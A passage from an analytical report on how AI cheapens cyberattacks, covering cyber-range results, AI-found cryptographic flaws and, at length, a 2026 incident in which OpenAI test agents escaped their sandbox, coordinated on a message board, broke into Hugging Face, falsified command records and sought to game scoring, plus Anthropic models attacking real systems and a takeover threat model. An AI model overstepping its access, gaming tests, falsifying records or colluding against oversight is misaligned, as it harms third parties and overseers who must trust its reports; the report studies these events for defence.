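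The risk of punishment is also a cost, and cheaper computing does not reduce it. Suppose the criminal in the example expects to lose $5,000 on average to arrest or confiscation. Targets then have to be worth more than $150,000 if the attack itself costs $10,000, and more than $50,000 even if it is free. Police and investigators can therefore keep some attacks unprofitable however cheap they become, provided that AI does not also make attackers harder to identify.

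Thresholds of this kind matter less when profit is not the motive. A state's spies may spend almost any amount to reach one particular target. An AI agent that works around a restriction to finish its assigned task does not weigh expected profits either. Its limits are its time and computing budget.

### Security levels defined by the attacker's budget

Some security standards are written in terms of what attackers can afford, so a change in prices alters what the standards require. A prominent example concerns the weights of AI models, the numbers that training sets. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, a US research institute, defined five security levels by the strongest kind of attack that each should be able to stop:

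| Security level | Attackers | People and time | Budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state hackers on a routine operation | 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
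| 5 | The most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

If AI makes all the work in an attack ten times cheaper, an amateur's $1,000 buys what used to cost $10,000, so a company needs level 2 protections to stop the people level 1 was meant to stop. A professional's $10,000 buys what used to cost $100,000, which is a tenth of a syndicate's budget. Level 2 protections may or may not still stop the professional, because the levels do not describe attackers between a professional and a syndicate. If prices fell a hundredfold, the professional's $10,000 would buy what used to cost $1 million, a syndicate's whole budget.

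Money is only part of what separates the levels. The stronger attackers in RAND's scheme also have skilled staff, hacking infrastructure built up over years and, if they are states, legal powers and access to communications networks. AI can supply some of the skill, but it can't give a criminal the legal power to make a telephone company cooperate. Cheaper work should therefore narrow the gaps between the lower levels more than those between the upper ones. A company that wants to keep its rating has to check regularly whether its protections still stop the attackers the rating covers, even if the company itself hasn't changed anything.

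### When a hard barrier is weaker than believed

Cryptography is the standard example of protection that holds even when attempts become much cheaper. It relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, and a shortcut can weaken it far more than cheaper guessing can. If guesses became a million times cheaper, a 128-bit key would still be out of reach. But if a mathematical flaw cut the key's effective strength to 64 bits, the computer that needed 5 billion billion years to find it would need about three and a half months.

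AI has already helped find a shortcut of roughly that size. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported that researchers using Mythos Preview had effectively halved the key strength of HAWK, a proposed digital signature method designed to withstand future quantum computers. The search took 60 hours and about $100,000. No working system was at risk, because HAWK was not yet in use.

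On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptographic systems in current use. The agencies said the discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and "have always existed", so for as long as people had relied on this barrier, it had been weaker than they believed. Since two companies found weaknesses separately, others with similar models may be able to find them too.

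The public still can't tell how much weaker the barrier is. Neither the companies nor the agencies have named the affected algorithms or said what resources an attack would require, and Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods. A discovery could greatly reduce the work needed for an attack and still leave it impractical for anyone. Experts interviewed in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves, the two most common kinds of public-key cryptography. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects this and other reactions, but the official statements do not confirm that the problem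 is that broad. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that the experts who could explain the matter are staying quiet.

The two companies said that the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green had argued in July that AI became good at this work at about the best possible time, because the world is already replacing its older algorithms. In the best case, problems that survive attacks by AI will deserve more trust than they did before. Green also allowed that AI might undermine all of the hard problems, leaving nothing to switch to.

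A flaw in a widely used algorithm is also a common-cause failure on a very large scale. Only one party has to find it, and everyone who learns of it can then use it against every system that relies on the algorithm. It can even expose past messages, because replacing the algorithm does not protect those already recorded. The NSA (2026), the US agency responsible for protecting classified networks, warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later.

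Defenders therefore need to be able to replace a hard barrier quickly. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) describes this ability, called cryptographic agility, as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. The NSA recommends buying equipment with enough spare memory and processing power to run future algorithms. Some devices have cryptography built in so deeply that it is difficult or impossible to update, and their owners may have to replace the hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI originally planned to take several years to switch to quantum-resistant encryption, but they now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move their critical systems sooner.

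## What tests of long attack sequences have found

A cyber range is a simulated computer network built for attack and defense exercises. An AI agent on a range has to complete many different steps in order, so the test measures how far it gets through the sequence, unlike tests of single skills. Several of the best-documented ranges belong to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models before and after release.

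### Two simulated networks

AISI's first two ranges are The Last Ones, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to capture, and Cooling Tower, an industrial control system that takes seven. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, The Last Ones has about 20 machines in four separate parts. Its designers arranged weaknesses into a route from the first step to the last. The agent starts with access to the network, receives a goal and works without human help.

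AISI counts the steps the agent completes and averages the count over several runs. A run ends when the agent finishes or uses up its token budget, usually 10 million or 100 million tokens. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers charge for them.

An agent whose first idea fails can try another without starting over. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* points out that these ranges also had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The agent therefore keeps its progress, has a limited number of tries, and faces a detection chance (d) of zero. Premise 4 of the argument about cheap steps, that failures set the agent back little and go unnoticed, is true on these ranges by design, so the results are not evidence for it.

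### From two steps to the whole network

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With 10 million tokens per run, the average number of steps models completed on the corporate network rose from 1.7 for OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) to 9.8 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The industrial attack was harder despite having only seven steps. The most recent models averaged 1.2 to 1.4 steps, and no run completed more than three.

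Ten times as many tokens let the models complete up to 59% more steps, with no special skill needed from the operator. Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps with 100 million tokens, about six more than with 10 million. This is a modest gain, because an agent that keeps its progress should have finished all 32 steps on ten times the budget if the later steps were as easy as the first ten. Either the later steps are much harder, or extra tries by the same model mostly repeat the same mistakes.

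In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 runs with up to 100 million tokens each. It averaged 22 steps per run, so switching from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview at an equal budget added about as many steps as giving Opus 4.6 ten times the budget had. Mythos Preview did not finish Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office systems.

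AISI then tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to its May post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* In the same post, AISI estimates that the length of security tasks models could complete 80% of the time had been doubling every 4.7 months, and that both Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were well ahead of that trend.

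AISI has published two estimates of how long The Last Ones would take a human expert. Its study of seven models gives 14 hours, while its April post on Mythos Preview gives 20 without explaining the change. Both describe a 32-step attack on a corporate network, so the second figure is probably a revised estimate for the same test. The gap is small compared with the usual error in such estimates and does not affect step counts, but it matters when converting steps into hours. The best run in the seven-model study completed 22 steps, which AISI estimated would take an expert about 6 of the 14 hours. Comparing those 6 hours with the later total of 20 would understate the agent's progress.

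### What 3 runs in 10 would mean for each step

If all 32 steps were equally hard and independent, and a run ended at the first step the agent failed, the formula pⁿ would imply a success chance per step of about 96.3% for finishing 3 runs in 10 and about 98.4% for finishing 6 in 10. Raising the success chance of each step by about two percentage points would therefore have doubled the chance of capturing the whole network.

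The steps are not equally hard. In the 14-hour estimate, the first 22 steps take 6 hours, or about 16 minutes each, and the last ten take 8 hours, or 48 minutes each. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Mythos Preview's April results also suggest that the later steps are harder. It completed three of its ten runs and averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. If every step had carried the same 3.7% risk of failure, the failed runs would have averaged about 12.

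AISI counted only whether an agent got past a step before its tokens ran out, and the agent may have failed at that step many times first, so 96.3% is not the chance of success per try (p). A larger token budget would raise the figure without any change in the model, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to do better with more than 100 million tokens. The figure also depends on how the designers divide the attack into steps. The same version of Mythos Preview that seems to manage 98.4% per step on the other range finished the seven steps of Cooling Tower in 3 runs out of 10, which implies only 84% per step.

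Ten runs are also very few, so the doubling from 3 to 6 successes is weak evidence of improvement. The 95% confidence interval for the true success rate is about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and 26% to 88% with 6 in 10. Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, gives a 37% chance of a gap at least this large between two equally good versions. The reported count for GPT-5.5 also changed, from 2 finished runs out of 10 in The Decoder to 3 out of 10 in AISI's May post. The newer version also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of improvement.

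### A harder range with no planted route

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security than The Last Ones, and its designers did not plant a route for agents to find. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had succeeded in every completed run. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 out of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 out of 11. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time. AISI spent five months building the range and had expected it to remain unsolved for much longer.

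Twelve successes in a row are firmer evidence than 3 in 10, though a model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of producing them. The jump from no successes to only successes is harder to interpret. On a chain of 32 equally hard steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99.9% would raise the chance of finishing from 3% to 97%. But the same jump would occur if the older model could not do one of the steps and the newer ones could. AISI's description of the runs gives some support to the second explanation, because both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges.

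Some of the test conditions favored the models. AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make them refuse such work. A setup mistake also gave them more initial access than AISI had intended, so the result combines breaking in with moving around once inside. AISI plans to test the two separately. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) adds that AISI had turned off one set of built-in Windows protections because they worked poorly in the simulation. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, so the models had less to explore but also fewer ways in. Even so, AISI regards the result as "a floor, not a ceiling" (quoted in Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*, 2026), because the models can probably do more than this range required.

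The models had no internet access during these runs. In August, AISI had reported that agents in an earlier test had used the internet to act against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI then paused its riskiest tests, and resumed most of its work around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring (*Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

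Less restricted models are some months behind the leading ones. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, with Anthropic's leading model from June. The two performed about equally well on three new ranges with stronger security than the early ones, and neither completed AISI's hardest range. The developer of an open-weight model cannot withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

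### Single skills and whole attacks

The security company Irregular tested GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on short tasks and multi-stage attacks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate rose from 94% to 100% on short network attacks, from 85% to 100% on finding and exploiting flaws, and from 27% to 59% on multi-stage attacks. These results are consistent with modest gains on single steps compounding over a sequence. They don't prove it, because the long attacks were not made up of the short tasks, and a score of 100% hides any improvement beyond what the test can measure.

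The supporting software matters as well as the model. The consulting firm Booz Allen tested 18 models without such software on a defended corporate network. Only Claude Mythos completed the hardest task, taking control of the network without being given a login. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th, with 13 points to Mythos's 80. But Sonnet 5 performed about as well as Mythos when the firm connected it to hacking tools and a program that kept it on task, according to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking*. Booz Allen sells a product that defends against AI attacks, so it has an interest in alarming results, but the comparison suggests that p can rise sharply without a new model.

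Some critics suspected that Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos Preview could do. In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), the research organization Epoch AI examined the public evidence and reached different conclusions about two steps in an attack. For writing exploits, it combined about 15 benchmarks and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months). Part of the dispute arose because people compared GPT-5.5 with an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or used tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

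Epoch AI considered the size of the advance in finding flaws unclear. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organizations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models for this work, so the surge may have come from more searching rather than better searching. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that AI tools had already examined, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that the capabilities were more than hype. For writing exploits, p clearly rose, but the increase in discoveries may owe more to the number of tries.

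### What an attack costs

Prices have fallen even where success rates have not changed. AISI compared Claude Opus 4.5 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model that came out five months later, on short tasks that both always solved. Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek cost $0.28, so the price per try (c) fell 45-fold while p stayed the same.

Cheap runs are less useful for long attacks if the agent doesn't finish. A run of 100 million tokens on one of AISI's ranges cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. But DeepSeek did not get as far through The Last Ones as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models even when it was new. An attacker could buy about seventy DeepSeek runs for the price of one Opus run, but they would help little if they all stalled at the same step.

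Both Astra models always succeeded on Zero Energy, but the newer one completed the attack in less time and for less money. The median successful run took GPT-6 Astra 42.6 hours and cost $429. Zorz gives 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The time saved may matter more than the money, because a faster attacker is more likely to get past each hurdle unnoticed, as in Lohn's Delay model.

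Simulations don't show whether these prices apply to real systems, which grow without an overall plan and contain mistakes that nobody planted. AISI therefore tested several models on a copy of its own cloud platform that had the same defenses but no real data. Starting with an ordinary researcher's access, one model found a five-step path to other users' data. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* reports that finding this path cost under £150 in tokens, and the whole two-week project under £1,000. AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it.

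The £150 covered finding the path. Until AISI fixed the mistake, anyone who knew the path could have repeated it for much less and with a much better chance at each step. Later attackers may therefore face a shorter and more reliable chain than the first one did. The figure also excludes human work. In one method, AISI's teams asked a model only to read the platform's source code, and it produced so many exaggerated warnings that experienced engineers had to spend a lot of time sorting them. An attacker could sort them more easily, because trying a supposed flaw quickly shows whether it works.

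RAND's evidence concerns people without expertise. In an earlier study, novices and more technical users spent up to eight hours on hacking exercises with chatbots available in August 2025. They almost never solved the harder exercises, and AI help made no statistically significant difference. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an agent that can run programs itself, using models available in April 2026. It solved each exercise in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20.

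In the second test, the researchers gave the agent simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge and stepped in only when a program hung. They infer that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same, though no novices took part. That seems reasonable for exercises of this kind, which are self-contained and have a solution. The test is weaker evidence that a novice could choose a target or escape arrest.

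Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model save time and money by using progress that a different model had left on a target. Lohn's reassuring results assume that attackers don't share what they learn, but the second model could use the first model's progress without communicating with it, because the traces were still on the machine. A defender who only partly repairs a system after an intrusion may leave the next attacker with fewer steps to take.

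### Networks that respond

The best models now succeed in nearly every run on the hardest published range, a test network where nobody responds to attacks, for a few hundred dollars or less. The success rate and price don't carry over directly to a network with active defenders, because agents in these tests can fail as often as their budgets allow. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI system was watching for intruders or trying to remove them.

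There is some evidence that agents are easy to notice. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a study on another set of test networks, found that agents left warning signs when defenses were active, had trouble with long chains and varied greatly from run to run. In Irregular's tests, GPT-5.6 Sol had a 51% success rate at evading detection and GPT-6 Astra had 52%, even though the newer model was much better at multi-stage attacks. That counts against the word "every" in Premise 3. Detection also depends on the monitoring. During AISI's cloud exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity, while a more advanced one picked up some of its more aggressive behavior.

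In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an attacking agent on the same networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, of six and 30 machines, the most effective defense cut the attacker's success from 100% to zero. In a military scenario, the attacker captured all 16 machines without a defender and none with one. Defense was less effective in a simulated company, where it slowed the attacker to a third of its former speed and reduced the number of captured machines by 45%.

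These results show that a live defender can make a large difference, but they don't show how much of that difference comes from detection. The defending agents also made the machines' settings more secure, which lowers p directly. Attacks on the six- and 30-machine networks ended after an hour, so a defense that only delayed the attacker for that long counted as a complete success. Most of the researchers work for companies that sell security AI or test ranges, and their attacker used models from before the Astra generation. AISI has said it plans to add active defenses to its own ranges.

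Detecting the attacker was not enough to protect the simulated company. When the researchers had a smaller model defend it, that model detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger one had, but then failed to change the passwords and locked itself out. The attacker captured 11 of the 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

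## An escape from a test environment in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an environment meant to isolate them and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to do either. Unlike the agents on AISI's ranges, they faced real defenses, including OpenAI's measures to contain them and Hugging Face's measures to keep out intruders.

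Two detailed accounts appeared on 26 August. One is a technical report by OpenAI. The other, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), gives an outside view. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. They spent six days at OpenAI, took no payment and had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' runs to analyze.

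### The test environment

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that tests whether a model can turn a given flaw in a program into a working exploit. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the safeguards that normally block such work. Each agent had its own sandbox, with no direct internet access and no intended contact with other agents. But the agents needed software packages, which they got through a shared internal service connected to both the sandboxes and the internet.

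About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained for persistence and teamwork and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Two alerts and a restart

Agents had misused the shared service since at least May. During a training run that month, an agent that lacked a file left a note in the service asking other agents for it. Others found the note and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* lists it among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on.

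On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator control of the service. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test and saw that agents were using the service to exchange messages and move through the network. The staff on call advised that the run did not need to stop, and the activity continued for another week, until it overloaded the service late on 4 July.

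Staff responded more strongly to the second alert, on 5 July. They found the break-in, took the service offline, canceled the agents' credentials and closed the paths the agents had used. A rebuilt service came online early on 6 July without the old messages. But the leaders of incident response did not yet understand how much the agents had been communicating, and OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July.

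Three attempts to reach the internet through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July. Just after midnight (UTC) on 8 July, about 47 hours after the rebuild, agents got through again.

### The intrusion and its discovery

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials openly visible on the internet and shared them with the other agents. Early on 11 July, an agent obtained private data from one of Hugging Face's servers. Eleven and a half hours later, an agent ran its own commands there. Within another 13 hours, agents had administrator access to several groups of machines. By 13 July, they had run commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories, along with passwords and some internal data.

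At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents stopped at the same moment, including the ones coordinating the work. Wijk and colleagues think an unrelated process shut them down, so luck may have limited the damage as much as any defense did. The attack had lost most of its force by the time Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July.

On 16 July, Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced that an autonomous AI system had broken into the company's systems. The company had recorded more than 17,000 events but did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data. It connected the two cases only after an alert on 19 July about another break-in, this one within its own systems. Its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on 20 July, 12 days after the agents had reached the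 internet and 23 days after the first alert.

### What the agents were after

OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents after the restart. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them shared information on an improvised message board, where they had left over 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Once the attack was under way, more than 90% of the agents active on the board took part.

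OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by looking online for solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators put more emphasis on how the agents expected to be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had found a general way to work out the answers, but they expected the scoring program to check how they had got them. Most attacked Hugging Face for clues about that program. OpenAI's scoring included no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the answers they already had, without breaking into another company's systems.

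### One service behind several walls

Premise 1 of the argument is that harm requires passing several hurdles in sequence. Agents in OpenAI's environment seemed to face at least two, the sandbox and the controls on outgoing network traffic, but they reached the internet through the shared service on 8 July, a day before any of them is known to have broken out of a sandbox into the machine beneath it. After breaking out, one agent tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked that attempt, and the agent went through the shared service instead, a route the controls did not block.

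Premise 2, that the hurdles are independent, was false for the same reason. Supposedly separate agents used the service to reach the internet, communicate with each other and store stolen credentials. A flaw in it therefore weakened several kinds of isolation at once, which makes the escape a common-cause failure. OpenAI likewise concluded that controls for prevention, detection and mitigation must be "robust and independent of one another".

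The escape is therefore poor evidence that small gains in skill compound over many hurdles, but it shows that a defender can overestimate how many hurdles there are.

The intrusion into Hugging Face was more like a true chain, because the agents needed credentials before they could obtain private data and used each gain in access to get the next. Some steps there also failed. One agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol got into a server but failed to reach the wider system from it.

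### Separate runs with shared progress

OpenAI had isolated the agents from each other, much as attackers are in Lohn's model, but the message board let them communicate. When one agent posted a discovery, hundreds of others could start from it.

Suppose there are five hurdles and each try at a hurdle has a 1% chance of success. If 700 isolated agents each make one run, which ends at the first failure, the chance that any of them passes all five is about 7 in 100 million. If every try instead starts from the furthest point any agent has reached, 700 tries give an 83% chance. A channel between agents can therefore matter more than the skill of any single agent. These figures do not describe the incident, because the real agents made many tries each and copies of one model tend to fail in the same places.

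Progress also carried over after the agents that made it had stopped. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, which then assigned work to hundreds of others. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run.

Rebuilding the service erased the agents' messages but may not have erased all their progress. OpenAI had trained the research model during the weeks when agents were using the earlier board. It found that training had rewarded this kind of improvised cooperation, and thinks this probably made the idea more obvious to agents during the test. If so, some of the progress was stored in the model, where cleaning the environment could not remove it. Similarly, on 19 July, agents running on a different internal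 model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind.

### Whether the steps had become cheaper

The incident provides less evidence about Premise 3, that AI progress makes every step cheaper or more likely to succeed. Hugging Face wrote that AI tools lower the cost of a broad, patient campaign with many stages, but gave no figures, and OpenAI has not published what the runs cost. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, assumed that the bill was astronomical and pointed out that attackers also have budgets and pay for computing whether or not a try succeeds. He was writing on 23 July, before most of the details were public, but his objection still holds, because OpenAI paid for every try and a criminal would have had to weigh that cost against the expected gain.

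Individual steps may not have required unusual skill either. According to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind*, security researchers who studied Hugging Face's timeline said the agents used old techniques that any capable human team would use. But the agents also found previously unknown flaws in the shared service, so this description fits the intrusion better than the escape.

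Agents worked hard on ways to delete parts of their own past records and to force their test machines to restart, but the investigators found no sign that they had managed either by 13 July. This suggests that the premise does not hold for every step.

### Failed tries and unheeded alerts

Premise 4 combines two claims, that the attacker loses little from a failed attempt and that the defender does not notice failed attempts in time. The first claim was largely true here. An agent that failed lost at most its own task, and many had already concluded that their task was impossible or that they had ruined their chance of passing. Coordinating agents looked for others near the end of their budgets and urged them to try risky experiments for the benefit of the group. One agent agreed to run a test that might crash its machine and never reported back. The others took its silence to mean that the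 machine had crashed, and warned everyone not to repeat the test.

The second claim needs correcting, because OpenAI's tools did detect the agents, on 27 June and again on 5 July. The first alert did not lead anyone to stop them, and the second led to a repair that lasted two days. The detection chance in Lohn's model should therefore be the chance that a failed attempt leads to an effective response, which can be much lower than the chance that it triggers an alert.

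In the earlier example with 15 hurdles, a single campaign gets through unnoticed about 4.5 times in 100,000. If the alarms are just as sensitive but only one alert in ten leads the defender to stop the attack, the campaign succeeds 26% of the time.

The records a defender would use for detection were also less reliable than they looked. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, agents falsified the record of some of their own commands. The cases Wijk and colleagues found were small and obvious tests, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the scoring program, not people. The investigators could not rule out more careful falsification, which would have been harder to find.

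### How far the case generalizes

Several conditions made the incident more likely than it would be in ordinary use. ExploitGym's 898 tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. OpenAI had also let some agents reason at far greater length than its customers can, and those allowed to reason longer were more likely to join the board.

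The safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products were also off. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often a model compromised systems outside its task during ExploitGym. Adding the instructions and supporting software from its products could cut that rate more than 100-fold. A proportional reduction in the attack would have meant seven agents joining instead of 700. The effect might have been larger, because most agents joined only after others had made progress, and so few agents might never have built a working board. It might also have been smaller, because a single agent found the credentials that made it possible to get into Hugging Face.

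OpenAI called these experiments preliminary, and they measured how often a model tries to escape, not how likely an attempt is to succeed. The results are reassuring about accidents with products that keep their safeguards, but not about deliberate attacks by someone who leaves the safeguards off.

The evidence has limits too. The outside investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all of its data came from after the restart. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. The investigators could not run the research model themselves. There was so much material that they had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved. They caught it making several errors and could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose.

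### A configuration failure or a warning

Many commentators blamed OpenAI's setup more than its models. *AI vendors can't be trusted to secure their systems* quotes a TechCrunch article in which Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai wrote that OpenAI had failed to configure its environment properly. In WNYC's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, Hannes Cools stressed that people had chosen to switch off the safeguards, while Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University was struck that the system had carried out the hack by itself. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*, the security professor Alan Woodward denied that the agent had "gone rogue", arguing that it had cheated on the task it was given. Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur, thought OpenAI should probably have completely isolated the test environment.

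Saxe's proposal amounts to a hard barrier. OpenAI's environment resembled one because the agents had no direct connection to the internet, but the shared service left a gap. Full separation would have made the test somewhat less realistic or convenient, since agents need packages to work, although OpenAI could have copied a fixed set of packages into the environment beforehand.

The configuration view explains the escape better than it explains what followed. Hugging Face had its own engineers and defenses, and OpenAI's settings did not affect how well those defenses held. OpenAI had also just repaired its environment when the agents escaped in July through flaws that were unknown at the time. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* objected that few people seemed ready to face what the incident implied.

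Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, took a much graver view, speaking personally and not for METR. Half a year earlier, the typical known case of cheating was a single agent that edited a test or opened a file of answers. Cotra judged that the incident was more than 50% of the way from such cases to a full AI takeover. In the feared route to takeover, agents first keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. They disable the systems meant to find it, draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company's work. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step within six months, by the end of February 2027.

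That estimate extrapolates a trend from very few cases. The agents in July wanted to pass a test, and they made little effort to hide from people. Cotra accepts this but argues that they could easily have hidden if their aims had required it. This seems right given their skill, since they organized hundreds of participants, kept projects going after their founders had stopped, and learned to falsify records. But one unusual test with impossible tasks is weak evidence about whether future agents will have aims that require lasting concealment.

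The configuration view and OpenAI's call for independent controls are more compatible than the public argument suggested. Every large system has mistakes in its settings, and many stay harmless for years because nobody searches thoroughly enough to find them. Thousands of persistent agents that share their findings do search that thoroughly, so an organization can no longer rely on a forgotten gap going unnoticed and needs a second, separate control behind it.

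### Similar incidents at Anthropic

Anthropic had warned of such behavior in April. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview described the model as the company's best aligned so far by essentially all available measures, but added that the model's rare misaligned actions "can be very concerning" because of its skill in cybersecurity. The card also reported problematic actions by early internal versions. Before using the model widely inside the company, Anthropic had for the first time set aside 24 hours to check whether it might damage internal systems.

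On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the environment connected to the internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* traced all four incidents to tests that the same partner had built. Claude's instructions falsely described the environment as a simulation with no internet access.

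The configuration view fits these cases far better than it fits OpenAI's. Nothing blocked the models from reaching the internet, so they didn't have to break out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a separate review of recent tests inside the company's own sandbox. The review found that models had made use of several misconfigured settings but had not broken through the sandbox to off-limits outside systems. Anthropic also reported in September that each incident involved a single copy of Claude, with no coordination between agents and no attempt to hide evidence.

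False information about the environment only partly explains what the models did. Anthropic's researchers altered the record of one incident so that it gave stronger signs that the systems under attack were real. When they gave this version to Mythos 5, the model acknowledged a higher risk of real harm but attacked anyway.

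## Safeguards that assume the model may be working against them

Developers use their most capable models internally to write code, run experiments and check other models' work, often with little supervision. They train these models to be trustworthy, but the training may fail without anyone noticing. AI control means safeguards designed to work even if the model is trying to defeat them. Monitoring, limits on access and human approval for risky changes can all count, as long as they don't depend on the model being trustworthy.

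Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), its April report on Claude Mythos Preview, relies on the distinction between whether a model attempts something harmful and whether the attempt succeeds. The model causes harm only if both happen. Training and alignment tests concern the attempt, while monitoring and security concern its success. Suppose a developer sees a 1% chance that a model would attempt sabotage and a 5% chance that an attempt would succeed. The risk is then 1 in 2,000. If the developer has misjudged the training and the model is certain to try, monitoring and security still keep the risk at 5%.

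### The argument from long sequences

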